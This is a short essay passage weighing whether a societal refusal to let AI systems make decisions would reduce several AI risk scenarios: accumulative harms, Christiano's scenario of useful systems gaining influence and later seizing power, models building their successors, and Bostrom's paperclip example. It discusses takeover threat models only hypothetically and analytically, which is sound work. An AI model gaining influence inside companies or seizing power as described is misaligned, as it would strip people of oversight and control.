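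Refusal would do less to prevent Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. It might keep automated trading from destabilising markets, but it wouldn't stop criminals from attacking power grids or governments from spreading deepfakes. The people who cause these harms use AI for their own ends and would ignore a rule about who may decide.

In Christiano's other scenario, useful systems gain influence and later seize power. If society never comes to depend on these systems, they lose that route to influence, but they could still gain it inside AI companies, where a public refusal doesn't apply. Warnings about models that build their successors also still apply unless the refusal covers research.

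Refusal barely changes the argument in Bostrom's paperclip example. If one system could become powerful enough to overcome all human resistance, it wouldn't matter whether officials or software had been deciding benefit claims. Only measures that stopped people from building such a system, made its goals safe or kept it contained would reduce that danger.
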